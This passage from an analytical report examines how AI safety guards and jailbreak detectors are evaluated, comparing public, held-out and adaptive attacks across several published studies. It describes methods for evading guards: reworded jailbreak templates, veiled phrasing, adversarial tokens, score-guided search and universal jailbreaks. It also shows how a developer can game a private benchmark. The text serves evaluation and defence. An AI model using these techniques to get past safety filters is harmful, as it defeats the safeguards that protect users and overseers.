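Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it equals the rejection rate. A developer could truthfully advertise that the probe rejected 99.5% of 27,728 attacks, with a 95% interval of 99.4% to 99.6%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it applies only to more prompts from Mosscap. Without Mosscap in the training data, the miss rate was 20.6%, about 41 times as high.

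One likely reason for the gaps is that recognising a dataset can give away the label. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises an Enron email by its formatting also knows that it is harmless. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points in accuracy across five mixed datasets. (Fomin left BIPIA out of that calculation because 95% of its prompts are malicious.)

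Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack. Mosscap was the only dataset devoted to extracting passwords, so part of the drop on Mosscap may come from a lack of relevant examples rather than the loss of clues about the source. Conversely, when two datasets are very similar, leaving out one keeps similar attacks in the training data. Fomin's probe had an accuracy of 71.1% on harmful requests when he left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both, because the remaining dataset had been helping the probe with the missing one.

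Fomin then tried seven remedies: training the probe to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, removing the activation patterns that best identified the dataset, two ways of weighting datasets by size, balancing the kinds of attack, balancing harmful and harmless prompts, and switching off features that depended on particular datasets. They changed overall performance by between -1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap. Removing the dataset patterns raised the result on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4. Some signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Fomin did not try every setting of these methods, so better tuning might still work.

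This experiment doesn't justify subtracting 8 or 16 points from a commercial guard's rejection rate. The probes are much simpler than most guards, and the gaps are mostly in AUC, not rejection rate. Results on the same dataset also varied greatly between models. With InjecAgent left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the smallest Qwen probe caught none. The experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on familiar datasets and poorly on a new one. To measure the gap for a commercial guard, its developer would have to retrain it without each dataset in turn, which takes much more compute for a large guard than for a probe.

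### Does a fall from 1.000 to 0.000 show memorisation?

Neves and colleagues claimed in June 2026 to have found evidence of memorisation in Protect AI's detector, the one with more than 20 configurations. Its F1 was 1.000 on their 50-item test, which they describe as overlapping with public data, and 0.000 on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts. They concluded that the detector had failed completely to generalise to attacks published after its release.

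The 50-item test contains injections and jailbreaks, while the harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of plain harmful requests. Protect AI built the detector for injections, which plain requests don't contain. It warns that the detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks", but Fomin found that it flagged 73.6% of the jailbreaks in his data and none of the plain harmful requests. We should therefore expect a detector of this kind to score zero on JailbreakBench, whether or not it has memorised anything.

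The perfect score is also weak evidence. Neves and colleagues describe the 50-item test as a feasibility check that cannot support claims of statistical significance. Even if all 50 items had been attacks, catching every one would be compatible with a true rejection rate as low as 93%.

The paper also wrongly presents the detector's F1 of 0.000 as its best at any threshold. A guard that flagged all 200 prompts would catch all 100 harmful ones with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 must therefore come from a fixed threshold, at which the detector flagged none of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. Its AUC on the same prompts was 0.600, which is poor but better than chance. GuardNet's best F1 of 0.714 is only slightly higher than the score for flagging everything, and it came with a false positive rate of 53%.

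Protect AI's detector may still generalise poorly. In Akhi's tests, it caught about 92% of the synthetic attacks but only 36.7% of the injections in Deepset's dataset. Those sets differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show memorisation either. A convincing test would compare the detector's detection rate on injections from its training data with its rate on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, at the same threshold. Writing new prompts, as Young did, is one way to get the new injections.

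## What newly written, held-out attacks reveal

Evaluators who can't see a guard's training data can test the guard on held-out attacks, which weren't used to train or tune it. If the guard catches a much smaller share of these than of familiar attacks, familiarity may explain part of its advertised score.

### Ways to hold attacks out

| What the evaluator holds out | What the test measures | What the guard may still have trained on |
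|---|---|---|
| Attacks published after a certain date | how well the guard copes with change over time | older attacks that people repost or reword |
| A whole dataset | performance on prompts with new authors and a new format | the same kinds of attack from other datasets |
| A whole family of attacks | performance on an unfamiliar technique | the same requests in other disguises |
| A private set of prompts | performance on prompts the developer could not have copied | the techniques behind the private prompts |

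In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) held attacks out by date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They sampled many of the jailbreaks from a sharing site in proportion to each prompt's votes on a given day. Popular older prompts kept their votes, so the later months include old attacks as well as new ones, and the miss rate on the new ones alone was probably higher than 5.5%.

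Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Holding out attacks by date also requires knowing when the guard's training ended, because if a developer keeps updating the guard, a prompt that was new in March may be in the training data by June.

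When Fomin left out of training all datasets of one attack type, rather than a single dataset, accuracy fell much only on plain harmful requests. It fell from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% on indirect injections. Training on other jailbreaks or injections had therefore barely improved his probe's accuracy on a new dataset of the same type.

How well a detector catches a held-out attack family depends on how different the families are. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. When its developers left out each of four attack families in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false positives. All four families have the same goal, which may have made the missing one easy to recognise. Akhi's classifier,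 by contrast, missed most attacks in an encoding that was not in its training data.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the same guard model against two families of attacks. The attack success rate was 3% with the first family and 19% with the second, even though they evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour with the first and only 24 with the second. An evaluator who used only the first family would have greatly overestimated the guard's safety.

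A private test set prevents developers from copying its prompts, but the attacks may still use old techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language models from the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps the prompts secret. The techniques come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer may well have trained on them.

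MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a general safety benchmark with a public set of practice prompts and a private official set. If the two sets are equally difficult, a much higher score on the practice set suggests that the developer tuned the system to those prompts.

### How a private set wears out

A developer can learn a little about the prompts in a private test from each score the organiser reports. If a developer adds a rule that flags every prompt in Welsh, and the rejection rate on 1,000 hidden prompts rises from 97.0% to 97.4%, the developer knows that the set contains four Welsh prompts that the guard used to miss. Keeping the rule improves the score, even though the rule also blocks every harmless prompt in Welsh.

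*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the same problem in machine-learning contests. It cites Blum and Hardt, who showed that developers can overfit to a test set they have never seen. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The contest platform Kaggle limits the problem by showing contestants live scores on only one part of the test data and revealing their scores on the rest at the end.

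A test can become unreliable after fewer submissions when it reports detailed scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) calculates how large a test must be to track the best scores accurately over *k* submissions when developers can react to each result. The required size grows with the logarithm of *k* if the number of scoring criteria is fixed, but it can grow with √*k* if the number of criteria also grows, even only logarithmically. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

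This is awkward for guard tests, because readers need separate results for each kind of attack. One compromise is to give developers only an overall score while the test is in use, then publish the breakdown when retiring the prompts.

Testing a guard that runs only on its developer's servers leaks the prompts more directly, because the evaluator has to send them to those servers, where the developer can store them. If the guard's weights are public, the evaluator can run it privately.

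### Secrecy and reproducibility

Anyone can repeat a test that uses public prompts and check its labels, but developers can also train guards on those prompts. Publishing working attacks may also help attackers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) released 647 harmful requests in three wordings each, along with the guards' scores. Others can check that work in detail, but they can't assume that guards developed after September 2026 weren't trained on the prompts.

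Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and the measured error rates of their automated judge, but withhold the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full records, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. Everyone else has to trust these reviewers and cannot repeat the kind of label audit that Chouldechova and colleagues performed on published prompts.

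Evaluators can keep prompts secret and still publish enough for others to check the arithmetic. Young withheld the detailed attack templates but published category counts, several accuracy figures for each guard and some example prompts. Readers can use these to see that part of the study's main finding comes from how it was calculated.

### Young's public and new prompts

In November 2025, Young compared ten guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts gave a request a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the ten overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

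Young concluded that all the guards performed substantially worse on new attacks. The paper interprets the largest drops as signs of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the guards had been trained on them, though it acknowledges that the data can't prove this. It recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, not by their overall accuracy.

However, these figures are accuracies, and the two sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. The public set has 500 among its 1,300 prompts, while the new set has only 10 among 145. A guard's accuracy can therefore change between the sets even if it treats new and old attacks the same way. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of almost 32 points. A guard that flagged everything would rise from 61.5% to 93.1%.

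(The paper's table of sources lists 610 harmless prompts but gives their total as 510. The figure of 510 fits the overall count of 1,445 and the reported accuracies, so the calculations below use it.)

### The same comparison on harmful prompts alone

The paper doesn't give separate rejection rates for the public and new prompts, but its other figures confine them to narrow ranges. For Qwen3Guard-8B:

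1. It rejected 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767.
2. It classified 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, which is 49.
3. Between 0 and 10 of those 49 were harmless prompts that it correctly passed. It therefore rejected 39 to 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 28.9% to 36.3%.
4. The other 718 to 728 rejections were among the 800 public harmful prompts, for a rate of 89.8% to 91.0%.

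The gap in rejection rate is therefore between 53 and 62 points, about as large as the reported gap in accuracy.

By contrast, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B rejected 204 of the 935 harmful prompts and classified 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. By the same steps, it rejected 26 to 36 of the new harmful prompts (19.3% to 26.7%) and 168 to 178 of the public ones (21.0% to 22.3%). Its reported gap of 26 points therefore nearly disappears and may reverse.

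The reported gap arose because LlamaGuard-3-8B flags very little. It passed 97.3% of harmless prompts, which raised its accuracy on the public set, where harmless prompts are common. Even if it had treated public and new prompts alike, the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts would still have lowered its accuracy by about 24 points. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the mix accounts for only about 3 points.

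The same calculation works for six other guards. The last three columns are rounded, and the gaps are in percentage points:

| Guard | Reported gap in accuracy | Rejection rate, public | Rejection rate, new | Gap in rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
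| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

The table omits WildGuard because its accuracies on the two sets don't match its overall accuracy. It also omits a community version of LlamaGuard because the paper gives no separate figures for it.

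Four guards clearly did worse on the new harmful prompts. For the other four, the data are compatible with little or no drop. With 135 prompts, the 95% interval extends about eight points either side of the measured rate, and further if prompts in the same style tend to succeed or fail together. Sampling error could therefore account for the small gaps, but not for Qwen3Guard's. Even if Qwen3Guard correctly rejected 49 of the 135 prompts, its interval would extend only to about 45%.

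### Harder prompts and disputed labels

Qwen3Guard's gap is real, but the new prompts differ from the public ones in more than age. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and names this as a possible source of bias. All the guards combined let through 87% of the prompts with a corporate framing and 74% of those with a research framing, compared with 45% and 46% for the two public jailbreak collections. Even a guard that has memorised nothing will score lower on a harder test.

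Karne measured the effect of wording directly. Starting from 647 requests in three public test sets, Karne produced an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, and had human annotators confirm that the aim stayed the same. Each guard's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are the shares of harmful requests flagged:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
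| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Qwen3Guard's gap between blunt and indirect wording is 59 points, about the same as its gap on Young's prompts, so wording alone can produce a gap of that size.

Karne also shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations by the average difference between those for indirect and blunt versions of requests, leaving the text of the indirect requests unchanged. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the study's main model had answered, up from 26%. An average shift derived from harmless requests had nearly the same effect. A guard that treats blunt wording as a sign of harm would behave this way, whereas memorised test prompts would not explain the result.

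Training overlap may still explain Young's results, but the new prompts also differ from the public ones in wording and difficulty, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators (kappa = 0.89), but annotators can agree on a label that doesn't fit a guard's policy. A guard for harmful content could reasonably allow three of the published examples from categories that count as harmful: a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family, a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix, and a request to describe how a company would detect a disinformation campaign.

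Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of Qwen3Guard's gap, though. Its true rejection rate on the new prompts would be 90% only if roughly 80 to 92 of the 135 labels were wrong, all on prompts that it passed. Karne's results also show that indirect wording doesn't make a request harmless. The main model refused 344 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of those 344, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judging it against the original request.

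### Why a small gap is not a merit in itself

A guard that rejects half of all prompts at random has no gap between its rejection rates on old and new attacks. The size of this gap matters less to an operator than how many new attacks the guard catches and how many harmless prompts it blocks.

A guard can have a small gap between its rejection rates on familiar and new attacks because it misses many of both. Young suggests that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which has a small gap, may be a better choice than more accurate guards where operators expect new attacks. It rejected 46–53% of the new harmful prompts and passed 66% of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, also from IBM, has a reported gap almost six times as large, yet it rejected about as many of the new harmful prompts (43–50%), caught far more of the familiar attacks and passed 88% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B also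 has practically no gap, but it missed about three-quarters of the new attacks.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's low score may partly reflect the format of its output. Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. This is consistent with its 49.9% rejection rate only if more than a third of its outputs on those prompts contained no verdict the parser could read. A better parser might change the result considerably.

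### A test of 15 guards on reworded attacks

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two setups of the general-purpose model Mistral on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. In one test, they placed the requests inside DeepInception, a published jailbreak template with five variants, and then reworded the template while preserving its logic.

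These are miss rates for six of the guards. For the two template columns, a request counts as missed if at least one of the five variants got it past the guard:

| Guard | Plain request | Original template | Reworded template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 90% | 81% |
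| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 15% | 68% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 33% | 80% |

Miss rates rose for 14 of the 15 models, all except Llama Guard 2. Bassani and Sanchez concluded that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models may have been trained on DeepInception or similar attacks.

The stronger evidence for Granite Guardian comes from the safe prompts. Three of its four versions flagged 92% to 100% of safe requests in the original template, whichever variant was used. They seem to have flagged the template itself, regardless of the request inside it. The fourth version flagged between 1% and 100%, depending on the variant.

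The same evidence doesn't support the conclusion for ShieldGemma, which flagged none of the safe requests in the template. Llama Guard 3 8B also became much worse after the rewording, although its developers had not reported training it on adversarial attacks. The new wording was probably harder to detect in general, so the loss of a familiar template can't explain the whole increase in Granite Guardian's miss rates. Other evaluators could easily repeat the test of putting safe requests in an attack template, which helps to show whether a guard has learned to detect harm or only to recognize the template.

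Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the 100 unsafe prompts by hand in veiled language. Miss rates rose from 1% to 32% for Llama Guard 3 8B and by 21 to 42 points for the other models outside the Granite Guardian family. This agrees with Karne's findings, and the labels are less open to dispute than Young's because the original requests were plainly dangerous. The four Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9% of the rewritten prompts. Bassani and Sanchez warn against expecting equally good results on subtler requests, and a later Granite Guardian model missed at least half of Young's new harmful prompts.

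Disguising a request doesn't always make guards much less likely to catch it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares several guards on plain requests and attack prompts from S-Eval, a public benchmark. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard caught 72% of the plain requests and 65% of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 43% and 42%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 36% of the plain requests and 45% of the attacks. Because S-Eval is public, these results don't measure performance on new attacks.

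Changes to a prompt that aren't intended as an attack can also alter a guard's verdict. Many AI assistants add retrieved documents to a user's question before answering it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding these documents changed guards' verdicts on inputs in 10.9% of cases on average. On average, 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. Operators whose systems add documents should therefore include them in the test prompts.

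In Bassani and Sanchez's study, a single added token fooled the 15 guard models 44.5% of the time on average. They found these tokens with an automated search aimed at the models, so the figure measures an adaptive attack, not performance on a fixed set of held-out prompts.

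## What adaptive attacks show that fixed prompts cannot

Held-out attacks are new to the guard, but the people who wrote them didn't see how it responds. A real attacker can send a prompt, see that the guard blocked it, change it and try again. In an adaptive attack, someone revises the attack this way in response to the specific guard being tested.

### The average and the worst case

A rejection rate on a fixed list is an average. If *m*(*a*) is the chance that the guard misses attack *a*, a test with *n* attacks estimates

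average miss rate = (*m*(*a*₁) + *m*(*a*₂) + … + *m*(*a*ₙ)) / *n*.

An attacker doesn't have to send a typical attack from the list. Someone who can choose what to send cares about

worst-case miss rate = the largest *m*(*a*) among all the attacks they could find.

The two can be far apart. The blind-spot guard described earlier has an average miss rate of 1% and a worst case of 100%.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so an evaluator has to search for the worst ones. If the search finds an attack that gets through 90% of the time, the worst-case miss rate is at least 90%. If it finds nothing, either the guard is strong or the search was weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

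The usual metric for adaptive tests is the attack success rate within a certain number of tries, so a goal reached on the 50th try counts as one success.

### What the attacker can see and spend

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals ("white-box") | the model's weights and everything it computes | anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
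| Scores | the output and the scores behind it | customers of a service that returns scores |
| Decisions only | the final output, such as "flagged" or a refusal | ordinary users |

An attack is easier to improve when the attacker can see the guard's scores. If a change lowers a prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.80, the guard may still flag the prompt, but the attacker knows that the change helped. An attacker who sees only the guard's decisions would get the same answer for both versions.

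Anyone can download guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, so attackers can have full access to the model. They can also practise on their own copy, where no operator sees their failed attempts or suspends their account.

Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs an AI agent twice with different instructions and looks for actions that appear both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, their attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of its design.

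Evaluators also have to state the attacker's budget, whether in queries, hours of work, dollars or participants, because a larger budget can only raise the success rate. Without it, "no attack succeeded" could describe one afternoon of testing or several thousand hours. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how hard it would be.

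### Four guards against an automated search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported using adaptive attacks against 12 defences designed to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Four of the 12 were guards that screen for prompt injections: Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark that simulates an AI agent using software tools. An automated search tried an injection, saw the guard's verdict and confidence score and how the agent behaved, and used them to write the next one. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's main model:

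| Guard | Attack success, one fixed template | Attack success, adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.)

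PIGuard is the clearest example of a weakness that a fixed test can miss. It stopped every attack that used the fixed template, but the adaptive search got past it in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced attack success even on the fixed template, so the fixed test was enough to reveal their weakness.

PIGuard was also the most resistant of the four to the search, but the agent it guarded completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a guard. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether such guards would still offer any resistance at an acceptable false positive rate. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since PIGuard caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo injections in the earlier test, which held its false positive rate to 1%.

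Without a guard, the search succeeded in every scenario. PIGuard prevented success in 29% of scenarios and Prompt Guard in 6%. With GPT-5 Mini as the main model, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with or without Prompt Guard.

The search had many more tries than the fixed template, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker with a constant 1.5% chance per try would need about 46 tries, which is PIGuard's median, for an even chance of success. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving a non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries.

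These results have other limits. The tests of guards covered only prompt injections, so they don't show how well guards for harmful requests or jailbreaks would resist adaptive attacks. The search had access to confidence scores, which many attackers would not have. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing rates across the 12 defences, because they tested each defence with its original procedure. Even the four guards did not face exactly the same test, because the researchers left out some scenarios for Protect AI's detector, which had removed the information the attacker was supposed to steal.

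Nasr and colleagues still consider guards a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because guards are easy to add and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A fixed test can give reasonable evidence of how well a guard blocks these attacks, as long as its prompts resemble what such attackers send.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also used to test the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, since many people could attempt each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

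The contest also shows why an average over attempts can mislead when attackers adapt. One challenge ran on six model configurations, with and without Prompt Guard 2, and for five of them a larger share of submissions succeeded with the guard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions of it, and each new success raised the average. The guard itself probably didn't help the attackers. A better measure is whether anyone succeeded and how much effort it took.

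A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect of adaptation. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones for a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points for a small Llama model. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because the study ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which it had selected as vulnerable.

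He and colleagues also trained the agent's main model to check whether each action served the user's task. Six adaptive attacks then each succeeded in fewer than 10% of the 40 cases, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% for the two models. These results are encouraging, but with only 40 cases, an attack that succeeded three times could have a true success rate of up to about 20%. The developers also ran the attacks themselves, and others might try harder to break the defence.

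### A guard that held up better

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have withstood much more adaptive testing than most guards have. They block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

Anthropic's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a method that works on one question and fails on the next is much less useful. Testers therefore look for one especially bad case instead of averaging over prompts.

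*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of two versions of a guard system, whose results are easy to confuse. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version, a prototype, told them how it worked and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, so it was not a practical product.

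The second version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic tested it with a fixed set of computer-generated attacks. According to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the first version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week in February 2025. It counted 339 participants who passed at least one of eight levels, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

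The 4.4% figure is consistent with the universal jailbreak because the figure is an average over attacks that Anthropic had generated in advance, while the jailbreak is the best attack that hundreds of people could find in a week. An average over the 300,000 chats would have hidden the jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker might have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

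### The successor and what experts found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four designs, including their own implementation of the first generation. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
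|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate checks on prompts and responses | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version: internal probe, then a guard | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first-generation design got answers to all eight questions. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found none that did. According to Anthropic, the final version adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

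The final version has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the first generation's 1.87. The calculation treats queries as independent, but attackers learn from one query to the next, so the uncertainty is probably larger. The tests also used different main models, and the team changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way. The counts alone therefore don't show that the final version is harder to break than the others.

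The result for two guards in sequence also depended on who was attacking. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak for that design. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who reported only the programme's result would have been accurate but would have left out these jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the final version.

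Outside experts have also helped strengthen the classifiers. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team had worked with Anthropic to find and fix several attacks on the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases.

Anthropic's guards may be far stronger than the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, but the tests differ too much to show it. The automated search had access to confidence scores and needed only one success per scenario, while Anthropic's attackers had to get answers to most or all of a set of questions with a single method. Anthropic's guards also cover a narrow subject, so they can be strict about it without blocking much ordinary traffic. By contrast, an injection can contain instructions to do almost anything, including things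 that a user might legitimately want.

### Measuring what an attack costs

If a determined attacker can eventually break most systems, it makes sense to measure how much effort an attack takes. One measure is the number of queries, which Nasr and colleagues report. With PIGuard in place, the median number of queries before a success rose from 13 to 46, which is a real but small obstacle.

The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe its public leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72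 requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tries each attack on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that works reliably. This would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending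 on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for either model.

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They also depend on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Timm and colleagues consider the prices more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures.

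### From no successes to a minimum cost

Dividing by the number of jailbreaks is impossible when there are none. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead:

1. Suppose an evaluator tests *N* random attacks and none is universal. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/*N* of the attacks in the pool are universal.
2. If the share is 3/*N*, an attacker has to test *N*/3 attacks on average to find one. If the share is smaller, it takes longer.
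3. With an average cost of *c* per attack tested, the expected cost is therefore at least *cN*/3.

For example, 1,000 failures mean that an attacker would need to test at least 333 attacks on average, which would cost about $13,300 at $40 each. FAR.AI's own calculation gives a minimum of about $14,200, assuming the pool contains a universal jailbreak for random search to find.

This minimum depends as much on the test as on the model. Testing twice as many attacks without a success would double it, even with the same model. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every subject, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure can't show which of these is strongest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the spread in cost between models at more than a hundredfold, but this compares an estimate for the weakest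 model with a minimum for the strongest.

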